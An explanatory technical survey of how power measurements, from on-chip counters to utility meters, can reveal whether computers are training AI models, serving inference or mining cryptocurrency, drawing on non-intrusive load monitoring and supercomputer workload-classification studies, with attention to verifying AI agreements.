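# Inferring What Computers Are Doing from Their Power Use

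## What an electricity meter can see of a computation

Computers draw different amounts of electricity when they do different work. A chip multiplying large tables of numbers uses far more power than the same chip waiting for data, and the difference can be measured on the wires that feed it, though it gets fainter with distance. A power trace (a series of power or current readings over time) therefore holds some information about the work, and someone can collect it without a password or access to the software. From the trace, they can try to infer whether the computer was training an AI model, answering people's questions with a finished one, mining cryptocurrency, or doing something else.

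Grid planners want to know what AI data centres are doing because they are large loads whose power use can change all at once. A year of grid recordings at the US utility Dominion showed a rhythm of about 0.40 cycles a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how engineers model such loads. Engineers first mistook the rhythm for a stability problem in the grid, but it came from a computing load repeating the same cycle every two and a half seconds. Cloud providers, who rent out computers, already log power for maintenance, and a government might one day ask them which customers are training large models. People who propose agreements to limit AI development need a way to check what a data centre is doing without taking its operator's word for it.

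### Where to take the reading

The power reading taken closest to the computation comes from the processor itself. A modern data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) has small resistors in its supply path. The voltage across them gives the current, and software converts this into a power figure that the operator can print with one command. These counters cost nothing extra and cover every chip, but their readings have gaps. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100, two common data-centre models, the sensor samples only a quarter of the running time. When they ran one 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external measuring tool, notes that the reading also updates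 only about ten times a second.

A worse problem for a verifier (the outside party checking the machines) is that the operator may control the software that returns the numbers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that on-chip checks in general rely on the same chips to run the work and to provide evidence of what it is, and that tightening the chips' security can mean delaying or replacing them.

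A current probe avoids this. It clamps round the supply cable and senses the current's magnetic field, so it doesn't depend on the chip, and the verifier can own it. External instruments can also be fast; Yang and colleagues took 5,000 readings a second with a resistor-based device in the GPU's supply. However, Baker and colleagues estimate that while a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data centre, precise readings for each chip may require altering servers to fit thousands of devices, each between a chip and its power supply.

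The facility meter is further from the chips, on the supply to a rack, a hall or the whole building, so it measures their power together with that of everything else on the supply. GPUs typically account for a little over 60% of the energy in an AI server, according to measurements in *TokenPowerBench* (2025), and the building also uses energy for cooling. The equipment between the chips and the meter also blurs the signal. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so changes at facility level take at least roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* Buffers in the rack, backup batteries and site storage can smooth the trace further, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the path from chip to grid.

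The last instrument is the utility's own billing meter. Around 85% of US commercial meters record automatically, every 15 minutes or every hour, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). The operator has no control over the meter's software, but the readings lose nearly all the detail.

So power measurements taken farther from the chip tend to be more trustworthy but less detailed, although a good meter down the corridor can record details that a slow counter on the chip misses.

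### Training, inference and mining as electrical loads

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, by repeating one step many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model. In the backward pass, they work out how each weight should change. They then exchange results so that they all apply the same correction to the weights, and the next step begins.

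In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded power use every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further using the same steps as the original training. The forward pass drew high power briefly. The backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more, because a typical layer needs one large multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Whenever a run paused to save a copy of its work, power dropped to near that of an idle GPU.

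The main runs in that collection used four GPUs each. In a large run, thousands of chips must wait for the slowest one before continuing, so the whole cluster's power use dips regularly as they exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses GPU profiling studies to build a model in which high-power computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle. The rate at which the cycle repeats, often about once a second, is called the cadence.

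Sources disagree widely on how deep the dip is. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting equipment from these swings, describes large clusters shedding as much as 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. In Ko and Zhu's model, power during training drops by only about 30% of peak on average. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how well clusters overlap communication with computing, since chips that keep calculating while they exchange data never fall idle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a proposal to use grid operators' own control-room readings, describes the exchange as a brief spike in power, the opposite of the other accounts. This disagreement matters less for detection than it might seem to, because the change in power recurs once per step whether it is a dip or a spike.

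Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and raises its power draw to 80 to 90% of its rated power, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires fetching the model's weights from memory again, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time and power stays at 40 to 60%. A busy server handles many requests at once, some in prefill and some in decode, and its power draw depends on the mix. Its power draw also varies over the day with demand, which falls at night when most users are asleep.

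The contrast between inference and training grows with the number of chips. In training, where chips' power use rises and falls in step, ten thousand chips produce a swing ten thousand times as large as one chip's. If the chips fluctuate independently, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of their number, in this case a hundredfold. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) applies this square-root rule to independent inference servers. But Wang and colleagues found that inference power can also rise and fall regularly when a test program keeps a fixed number of similar requests running, because the requests start and finish together.

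Cryptocurrency mining draws much steadier power. A Bitcoin miner combines a block of transactions with a trial number, puts the result through a scrambling function called a hash, and checks whether the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. Every guess takes the same operations, and none has to wait for another machine, so the chips draw nearly constant power day and night until a fault, a hot afternoon or a high electricity price interrupts them. A flat, high line is only weak evidence of mining, since many pumps and heaters produce the same line.

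### What sampling and averaging remove

Whether any of these patterns reaches the trace depends on how often the meter takes a reading and how long each reading lasts. Take a small cluster that draws 100 kilowatts for 0.7 seconds while it computes, then 70 kilowatts for 0.3 seconds while it communicates, and repeats this exactly once a second. A meter that averages over one second gets

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 kilowatts.

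The next two readings are also 91 kilowatts. Starting the one-second window at a different moment doesn't change the result, because any full second contains exactly one full cycle. The meter measures the energy correctly but doesn't record the rhythm, so a machine drawing a steady 91 kilowatts would leave the same trace.

The general rule, which Kimpson and colleagues use in their model of a meter, is that averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies a rhythm of f cycles a second by

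|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

If power use rises and falls once a second, averaging over a tenth of a second keeps 98% of the swing, averaging over half a second keeps 64%, and averaging over a full second removes it entirely. Real rhythms are seldom exactly once a second. At 0.9 cycles a second, the one-second average keeps about 11% of the swing, which may or may not be detectable among everything else on the wire.

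Reading too seldom causes a separate error, even if each reading is instantaneous. A meter that reads our cluster once a second always samples the same point in the cycle and records a flat line. If the cluster instead runs at 0.9 cycles a second, each reading lands slightly earlier in the cycle than the last, and the trace shows a ten-second wave that does not exist in the cluster's actual power use. To follow a rhythm, a meter needs more than two readings per cycle. The simulations of Kimpson and colleagues call for at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

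A power counter on the chip can do worse than a meter outside if it averages its readings over time. Yang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's documentation describes the default power reading on the A100 and later designs as an average over one second.

A utility meter that records demand every 15 minutes cannot show individual training steps, but it does show the level of demand and how it changes over the day. Parshall uses the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is around 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night and much higher for machines that run round the clock.

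### Busy, what type, how much, what for

"Detecting AI from power" can mean four different things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A slow meter is often enough to tell whether a machine is busy, because idle power in an AI facility is around 20 to 25% of full power, according to Mughees and colleagues. Identifying the type of work requires the patterns described above and a meter fast enough to record them. Power is less helpful than it seems for estimating the amount of work, because the same chip can do very different amounts of useful calculation per watt. A meter can't show what the work is for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, which a meter doesn't measure.

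Cloud providers hold more than a power trace. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went through what providers can observe about their customers and how easily a customer could disguise it:

| Information | Do providers already have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
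| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data | No | Depends on the method of checking |

From the first three rows, Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate the amount of computing. They cite classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples) that sorted AI jobs by model design with 95% accuracy. They caution that in most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide what they were running. When the provider and the AI developer are the same company, nobody independent holds the records.

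Shavit proposes that firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, occasionally save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to provide a record of the training run, including its data, that reproduces the saved weights when partly re-run. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. This could answer questions about the amount and content of a computation that power measurements cannot. But it works only if no hostile government has subverted the firmware, and Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

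Baker and colleagues prefer not to depend on any one mechanism, so they describe six layers of verification: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The operator declares what it ran, and the verifier re-runs random pieces of it on trusted machines. The verifier then uses the sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, which is a narrower task than identifying unknown work from scratch. Unexplained power use, or declared jobs that seem unusually slow, would suggest that something else was running.

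That is an easier task, though Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think classifying work from measures such as power is likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They find it more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples from the machines under inspection.

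### Rare targets and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a test for training works. The detection rate is the share of training sites that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other sites that it flags. The chance that a flagged site is really training also depends on how common training is among the sites tested.

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites, 10 of which are training in secret, using a test with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The test flags about 10 of the sites that are training (0.98 × 10 = 9.8) and about 30 of the 990 that are not (0.03 × 990 = 29.7), so about three quarters of the 40 flagged sites are not training. If 500 of the 1,000 sites were training, the same test would produce 490 true flags and 15 false ones, and 97% of the flags would be correct.

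Many experiments use roughly equal numbers of each type of work, which is closer to the example with 500 guilty sites than to the one with 10. Plain "accuracy" can mislead even more, since a test that never flags any site is 99% accurate in the example with 10 guilty sites.

Repeating the test helps only in part. At a false-alarm rate of 3% a day, the test would flag an innocent site about eleven times a year. If the errors were independent, the verifier could require several flags before acting. But they may well not be, since a site with a harmless machine that happens to cycle once a second could trigger the test every day. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it usually means missing more real cases.

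How much 30 false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation of the site if the answer is unsatisfactory. That process is manageable for 40 sites out of 1,000. A grid planner who misjudges a few loads can correct the forecast, but a cloud provider that reports a customer to a regulator may not be able to retract the report. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for that use.

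## Recognising household appliances from one electricity meter

In the early 1980s George Hart, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began work on a device that would work out from a single meter how much electricity each appliance in a house used, without a sensor on any of them. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for US utilities, funded the project because utilities wanted to know what made up their customers' demand. Engineers now call the technique non-intrusive load monitoring.

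*Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (Hart, 1984) described a cheap computer at the meter socket that would use only voltage and current to determine which appliances the house contained, recognise each one when it ran again and, where possible, name it. *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (Hart, 1992) presented the theory, the algorithms and results from field tests.

### From steps in power to named appliances

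Hart's method works on changes in the total. When a house's power jumps from one steady level to another, something has switched on or off, and the software measures the jump in two quantities. Real power, in watts, is the power that an appliance turns into heat, light or motion. Reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive (VAR), flows into an appliance's magnetic field and back out again in every cycle of the mains without doing any work. If the current lags the voltage by an angle φ, then

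real power = V × I × cos φ, and reactive power = V × I × sin φ.

A kettle is a plain heating element whose current does not lag the voltage, so it draws almost no reactive power. A motor needs a magnetic field, so it draws both real and reactive power. The refrigerator in Hart's web overview, *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, draws 250 W of real power and 200 VAR of reactive power. A 250 W heater would cause the same jump in watts but none in VAR, so measuring reactive power as well makes it possible to tell the two appliances apart.

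The software then plots every jump on a chart with watts on one axis and VAR on the other. Jumps from the same appliance land close together, so it groups them into clusters. The refrigerator produces one cluster near +250 W and +200 VAR when it switches on and another near −250 W and −200 VAR when it switches off. The software pairs each "on" with the "off" that follows it to get the running time, then multiplies that by the power to get the energy. Finally, it names each appliance by comparing its size and timing with typical values. For example, a motor of about the right size that starts three or four times an hour is probably a refrigerator.

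Washing machines and dishwashers have more states than on and off, so Hart modelled them as finite-state machines, which list the possible states and the permitted moves between them. A frost-free refrigerator with a lamp inside had six states. During defrosting, its motor stops and a heater runs, so it draws a lot of real power but no reactive power.

### The additive model and its combinations

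Underneath the method is a simple equation. If a house has n appliances, its total power at time t is

P(t) = a₁(t)P₁ + a₂(t)P₂ + … + aₙ(t)Pₙ + e(t),

where Pᵢ is the power of appliance i, aᵢ(t) is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and e(t) is everything the model leaves out, such as meter error and small loads.

The obvious way to work out which appliances are on is to try every combination of on and off and keep the one whose total is closest to the meter reading. Each extra appliance doubles the number of combinations, so n appliances have 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten appliances and 1,048,576 for twenty. A computer can calculate a million totals, but the bigger problem is that many of them are too close to tell apart. If the twenty appliances drew 20,000 W with everything on, there would be an average of about 50 combinations per watt, and a meter accurate to one watt couldn't distinguish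 between them. A fluctuation of a few watts could change the best match to a completely different set of appliances.

Working with steps avoids most of this. If only one appliance switches between two readings, the difference between them is that appliance's power, positive if it switched on and negative if it switched off. Twenty appliances then give 40 candidates instead of a million.

A house with only a refrigerator and a kettle makes an easy case. Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, gives typical running powers of 94 W for fridges and 2,729 W for kettles in a set of British homes. The only possible totals are 0, 94, 2,729 and 2,823 W, and a morning's trace might look like this:

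| Time | Reading | Step | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 W | none | both off |
| 8:05 | 94 W | +94 W | fridge on |
| 8:10 | 2,823 W | +2,729 W | kettle on |
| 8:13 | 94 W | −2,729 W | kettle off |
| 8:20 | 0 W | −94 W | fridge off |

The kettle ran for three minutes and used 0.136 kilowatt-hours. The fridge ran for fifteen and used 0.024.

Changes in mains voltage can mislead the software even in this house. The power of a heating element varies with the square of the voltage, so if the voltage sags by 2% while the kettle is on, the kettle's draw falls by about 4%, or 108 W. That looks very much like the fridge switching off. In his 1984 report, Hart corrected for this by rescaling the measured steps to a standard 125 volts. Reactive power also helps, since it would change if the fridge had switched off but not if only the kettle's draw had fallen.

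### Hidden Markov models and neural networks

Another weakness of step detection is that if the software misses one "off", its records show the appliance as on until something corrects the error. Later researchers turned to hidden Markov models, which analyse the whole trace at once. Each appliance has a hidden state (on or off, or one of several settings) and a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The software looks for the sequence of states that maximises the probability of the switching itself multiplied by the probability of the meter readings given those states. A fridge that is running now will very likely still be running eight seconds from now, so a momentary dip doesn't count as a switch unless the readings strongly support it. But n on/off appliances still have 2ⁿ joint states, so the software has to approximate for a full house.

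Neural networks don't use the explicit equation. A typical one takes a stretch of total power readings and estimates what a single appliance was doing at its midpoint. The network in Ombiro's comparison takes 99 readings, or about 13 minutes, long enough to cover a kettle's whole run and part of a washing machine's programme.

*NILMFormer* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and *Ask for Any Appliance* (2026) presents a general model that a user directs with a prompt. *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025) used general-purpose language models with no special training for the task. They were less accurate than specialised networks but worked well in unfamiliar homes.

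### What happens in a new house

Published scores for this task range from about 0.53 to 0.98. The highest is weak evidence of how well the method would work in another home, because the researchers trained and tested their program on consecutive days in a single house. Ombiro tested how much such choices affect scores, using data from 20 UK households metered about every eight seconds for around two years. For each reading, the programs had to determine whether a fridge, washing machine, dishwasher, kettle or microwave was on. Ombiro tried 270 combinations of appliance, program, input features and ways of handling rare events.

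The score was F1, which combines the detection rate R (the share of true "on" readings that the program finds) with the precision P (the share of its "on" calls that are right):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When the programs were trained and tested on readings from the same houses, the best ones reached an overall F1 of 0.548. In a held-out test, which used houses that were not in the training data, the figure was 0.447, almost a fifth lower. Readings from one house reflect its own appliances, background load and residents' routine, and a program can learn these without learning what a fridge's power use looks like in general.

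Ombiro's detailed scores for each appliance come from the easier test, and even there they are modest. The kettle scored highest, at 0.570. The program was right in 78% of its kettle calls but found only 45% of the readings in which a kettle was on. The microwave scored 0.324. Plain accuracy hides such failures because these appliances are rarely on. In the simplest set-up, which used only the current total and the hour of day, two of the programs never detected a microwave yet were 99.6% accurate.

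A better program doesn't obviously fix it. In new houses a neural network scored 0.450, against 0.447 for the older methods. Its score rose to 0.496 after Ombiro used some of the training houses to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold for "on". The network was small and Ombiro didn't tune it, so neural networks can do better, and Ombiro cites one that scored 0.63 on held-out houses. But across the 270 combinations, the choice of appliance explained 38% of the variation in scores, and the choice of program only 8%. Adding information about the recent shape of the load, such as its average and spread over the previous two minutes, helped more than changing the program, and helped equally in familiar and unfamiliar houses.

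Recognition was difficult partly because two of the 20 houses had solar panels, which altered the total at the meter, and because some appliance labels were doubtful. One "fridge" drew about 1,007 W and was hardly ever on, and one kettle was recorded as running for 0.004% of the time.

### Loads that leave no usable step

An appliance that never switches, such as an internet router, adds a constant to the total, and the method can't separate it from the other constant loads. Dimmers and variable-speed tools change their power gradually, and Hart's overview describes them as difficult to monitor because they don't produce steps. Two identical 100 W lamps cause identical steps, so the software can count how many are on but can't identify which ones. Appliances that switch together are also hard to identify. If a 1,281 W microwave and a 94 W fridge start between two readings, the meter records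 a single step of 1,375 W, which matches neither.

Small appliances are hard to pick out among large ones. Hart found that those under about 200 W could be told apart by the shape of the current within each mains cycle, but recording that shape requires an instrument that samples much faster than a billing meter.

Hart warned in *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* that the technique had significant potential for abuse. Courts have since had to consider what electricity data reveals about a home. Households can use a battery to make the record less revealing.

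### Splitting a data centre's power among its servers

Data-centre operators have a version of Hart's original problem. Many have a meter on the whole hall or on each rack but not on each server, and adding server meters is expensive. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2016) concluded in *NIPD* that no household method would work there directly, because servers seldom switch on and off and many have exactly the same power rating.

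Their solution was to add information from inside the machines. In a data centre of 326 servers, they collected the total power every two seconds. Every second, they also collected each server's telemetry (readings a machine reports about itself): how busy its processor and memory were, and how much data was moving through its disk and network. They assumed that servers with the same hardware turn activity into power in the same way, roughly

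server power = w₀ + w₁ × processor use + w₂ × memory use + …,

and chose the weights w that made the sum over all servers match the meter best. This couldn't give the idle power w₀ separately for each type of hardware, so they went back to something very like Hart's steps. They switched groups of servers off and on and measured the change in the total.

The estimates for whole racks were off by 2.18% on average. For single servers the error was 9.61% at idle and 7.53% at full load. Tang and colleagues could check only these two conditions because they had no meters on individual servers. Starting from a rack's meter instead of the whole hall's cut the single-server error to about 6%, since the rack's total included less unmodelled equipment, such as network switches.

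Tang and colleagues estimated each server's power from its activity, but a verifier needs to infer activity from power. The equation could still help check an operator's reports, because undeclared work would raise the measured total above the prediction. But with an error of 2%, about twenty busy servers in a thousand could escape notice. And if the operator understated activity from the beginning, the fitting procedure would assign more watts to each unit of reported activity, so the predicted total would still match the measured one.

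*WattScope* (2023) needs less cooperation. It divides one server's power use among the jobs running on it, using a machine-learning method adapted from one used for buildings. On a production workload, the error was often below about 10%. This is closer to a verifier's task, but the method still only estimates how many watts each job uses and doesn't identify what the job is for.

Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, found a way to tell even identical servers apart using measurements taken outside them. The servers' currents overlap indistinguishably at the mains frequency, but each power supply also contains a circuit that switches tens of thousands of times a second to keep the current in step with the voltage, which leaves a faint ripple on the supply line. Small manufacturing differences give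 each unit its own switching rate. Six Dell servers with the same model of power supply switched between 69,548 and 70,113 times a second. As a server's power rises, the rate falls slightly (in the Dells) or the ripple grows stronger (in four Lenovo servers). Using one voltage sensor taking 200,000 samples a second, Sen Gupta and colleagues estimated the power of all ten servers over five days with an average error below about 7%.

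The ripple doesn't pass through transformers, so a large site would need many sensors, each covering up to about 200 ordinary servers. With that many servers on one sensor, some rates could coincide. Sen Gupta and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, but they tested only ten machines. The method's slowness is a bigger obstacle to recognising AI work. When a Dell server jumped from idle to full load, the estimate took nearly 30 minutes to catch up, so the method can't follow training steps that repeat every second or so.

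### A hall of identical processors

The additive model applies fairly well to an AI data centre, because the power of ten thousand chips is the sum of their separate draws, plus losses and cooling, but Hart's other assumptions fit less well.

Household appliances mostly differ in power, whereas the chips in a data hall are often all the same model. If each of ten identical chips is either idle or fully busy, there are 1,024 possible combinations but only eleven different power totals. The total for five busy chips fits 252 of those combinations. This may not matter to a verifier, since the number of busy chips matters more than which ones they are. But even the number is uncertain, because a busy chip draws far more power when reading a prompt than when writing an answer.

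Hart's shortcut also needs appliances to switch one at a time. In a large training run, thousands of chips change their power together, once per step. This makes it hopeless to follow individual chips from the total, but it makes the whole run easier to find because the chips act like one large appliance that keeps switching. It therefore makes more sense to treat each job, rather than each chip, as an appliance. The task is simplest when a hall is running only one training job. If the same meter also covers a large inference service, the verifier has to detect the training job's regular power changes within a load that varies continuously with demand, which is the kind Hart found difficult.

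The result from unseen houses is probably the most relevant to the experiments on computers. Fridges are fairly standard, yet programs still scored almost a fifth lower in new homes. Data centres differ in their chips, software, cooling and mix of jobs, and a verifier may have labelled traces only from sites whose operators agreed to provide them. Testing a method on the same machines that supplied its training data is therefore likely to overstate how well it would work at an unmeasured site.

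## Recognising jobs on supercomputers whose operators cooperate

Supercomputer centres are a convenient place to test such methods because their operators know what every machine is running. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, logs when and where each job ran, so researchers can check a guess based on power against the log. The centres also have their own reasons to look at power, such as detecting misuse. In 2014 some researchers used a US National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. Job logs are little help in detecting such misuse when they record only a file name that the user chose.

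Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) tried to recognise programs from a single meter on a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in experiments from 2015 to 2017. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, 2021) repeated the approach on one IBM server, hoping to help schedulers decide where and when to run each job. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022) released recordings of neural networks in training and invited others to beat their scores. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*) sorted a year of jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

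| Study | Machine | Signal and rate | Classes | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Rack of 36 nodes (servers) | Current into the rack, 120 readings a second | 10 programs | Random forest | F1 above 0.85 for 6 of the 10 |
| Köhler and colleagues | One server | Power at the wall socket, 200 a second | 6 programs | Nearest neighbour | F1 of 0.98, or 0.85 in a harder test |
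| Tang, Chen and colleagues | Cluster with two GPUs per node | Seven GPU counters including power, about 9 a second | 26 neural networks | Random forest | Up to 93% accuracy |
| Karimi and colleagues | Summit | Power of each node, once a second, averaged over 10 seconds | 119 groups | Neural network | 86% accuracy |

All four studies predate the current generation of AI models. The highest score came from the most controlled experiment, which used a single server with almost nothing else running.

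### How a trace becomes a label

The software cuts each trace into short windows and describes every window with the same list of numbers, called features. It does this because two recordings of the same program can differ in length and starting point, so they can't be compared reading by reading. Köhler and colleagues used four-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and joined neighbouring windows in pairs. Copos and Peisert joined four two-second windows and chose 24 feature values.

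The simplest features are the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically lie from the mean. Take again the small cluster that draws 100 kilowatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 kilowatts for 0.3 seconds, or 91 on average. With ten readings a second, the standard deviation is

√(0.7 × 9² + 0.3 × 21²) ≈ 13.7 kilowatts.

Shuffling the readings into a random order would destroy the rhythm without changing either number, so the software also needs features that depend on order. One is the ramp, the change in power over a fixed interval. Another is autocorrelation, which compares the trace with a delayed copy of itself. This cluster's trace repeats exactly every second, so its autocorrelation reaches the maximum of 1 at a delay of one second.

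A Fourier transform goes further and splits the trace into regular waves of different frequencies, with a strength for each. This is the spectrum. Köhler and colleagues kept the three strongest frequencies and their strengths. Wang and colleagues, whose traces of fine-tuning and inference appeared earlier, reduce the whole spectrum to one number, the spectral entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K,

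where K is the number of frequencies and each p is the share of the fluctuation at one of them. H is 0 if all the fluctuation is at a single frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly. Ten seconds of the example trace have 50 frequencies and give an H of about 0.26, because all the fluctuation is at one cycle a second and its multiples. After shuffling, H would typically be around 0.9.

The features then need a common scale. A window's energy might be in the thousands and its main frequency below ten, so a program that compares windows by distance would mostly compare energies. Köhler and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. Average accuracy in their trials was about 95% with this step and 70% without it.

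Finally, a classifier assigns the label. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar window in the labelled examples and copies its label. A random forest builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and picks their most common answer. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, which makes the forest less likely to fit quirks of its training examples.

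### Programs with and without a distinctive pattern

The ten programs on the Berkeley rack were benchmarks, small programs that imitate scientific work. Copos and Peisert ran each one 50 times with the same input. The classifier scored perfectly on three demanding programs that drew a lot of current, but it found only 3% of the examples of CG, which solves systems of equations. It often confused CG with EP, a program whose processors work independently and draw nearly constant current. It identified every example of IS, a sorting program, but only 17% of the examples it labelled IS were actually IS.

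Köhler and colleagues included CG, EP and IS among their six programs and still reached 0.98, so these programs can be recognised, at least under easier conditions. Their meters covered one server instead of 36, and they chose problem sizes that kept each program running for about five minutes, whereas IS finished in seconds in Berkeley.

In their harder test, Köhler and colleagues used versions of the same programs built with MPI, a different way of splitting work between processors, and varied the number of parts. The score fell to 0.85, and the classifier again had trouble with EP and IS. In a preliminary experiment, the classifier could also tell the MPI versions from the originals, with an F1 of 0.88. A trace therefore depends on how a program was written and launched as well as on what it calculates. This would help identify a particular piece of software, but it makes it harder to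 recognise a type of work in unfamiliar software.

A rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding the recordings of up to ten other programs to the target's. MiniFE, a heavy program, kept a precision and detection rate of 93% even then. But average accuracy fell as they added programs, and false alarms grew faster than misses.

They argue that adding recordings is realistic because each node runs only one job and the power of separate circuits adds up. This is reasonable for their rack, although each recording includes the idle power of the unused nodes, so adding them counts that power more than once. The argument wouldn't hold for jobs that share a machine. Köhler and colleagues point out that such jobs interfere with each other, so their combined power may not equal the sum of what each draws alone.

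### Telling neural networks apart

The MIT recordings are closer to modern AI work. They cover 3,430 jobs run on NVIDIA V100 GPUs, and each job trained one of 26 networks for images, language or graphs. The task is to identify the network from one minute of data, which contains 540 readings from each of seven counters: power, two temperatures, how busy the chip and its memory are, and how much memory is used and free.

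The most successful approach ignored the order of the readings. For each pair of counters, Tang, Chen and colleagues calculated the covariance, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. Seven counters have 7 variances and 21 covariances, so this reduced 3,780 readings to 28 numbers. A random forest using these numbers was right 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, slightly better than neural networks given the full sequence. On the first minute, its accuracy was only 82%. Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest that most jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whichever network the job then runs.

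This score is weaker evidence about power than it seems. The variance of power was among the three features another classifier relied on most, but the other two came from how busy the processors were, which a meter outside the chip can't measure directly. The test may also have been too easy. The data contain over 18,000 recordings because each GPU in a job has its own, and all the GPUs in a job do nearly the same thing. Unless the split between training and test data kept each job's recordings together, the classifier could have been tested on jobs it had already seen in training, recorded from a different GPU.

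The set also contained only training jobs, with no inference or mining, so the classifiers learned only to tell one network's training from another's.

### Grouping jobs that nobody has labelled

Most computing centres don't have thousands of labelled recordings. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, managed without them on Summit. They had 268 billion rows of power readings from 2021, which contained no information about jobs, so they used the scheduler's logs to find which nodes each job had occupied and when. They then averaged the power over ten-second intervals and across each job's nodes so that they could compare large and small jobs.

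Next, they divided each job into four equal parts and counted the rises and falls of different sizes in each part, such as rises of 50 to 100 watts. These counts, with the means and medians, made 186 features, which a neural network compressed to ten. A clustering program then found groups of many jobs with similar values. Staff inspected the clusters by eye and kept 119 that looked consistent, which became the labels for an ordinary classifier.

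A second classifier handles new kinds of job by measuring how far a job lies from the centre of each known group. If the nearest centre is beyond a set distance, it labels the job unknown. A verifier would want a similar method, since undeclared work may not resemble any recorded job.

Karimi and colleagues began with about 200,000 jobs, but only about 60,000 ended up in the 119 groups. They left out the rest, which were in small or mixed clusters or in none. So the 86% accuracy applies to the 30% of jobs that were easiest to group. Because the labels came from the power features, a correct answer means that the classifier put a job with others whose power use had a similar shape, not that it identified the program.

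Accuracy also fell over time. The 86% comes from a random split of the whole year, so the classifier had seen jobs from every month. When Karimi and colleagues trained it on only the first nine months, it correctly classified 92% of jobs of known types in the following month, but 49% over the following three months. It recognised unknown jobs more reliably, with 82 to 91% accuracy in the tests on later data. Karimi and colleagues propose re-running the clustering every three or four months and having a person approve each new group.

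Grouping jobs by power use can also put unrelated work together. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each program by how often its power reaches different levels between half and twice the GPU's rated limit. Among 18 programs, from graph analysis to language models, some from different fields used power in similar ways. Power settings for a new program can therefore be copied from a similar one, and predictions of the new program's power were off by 4% on average. But a verifier couldn't conclude that a job was AI because it fell in the same group as a known AI program.

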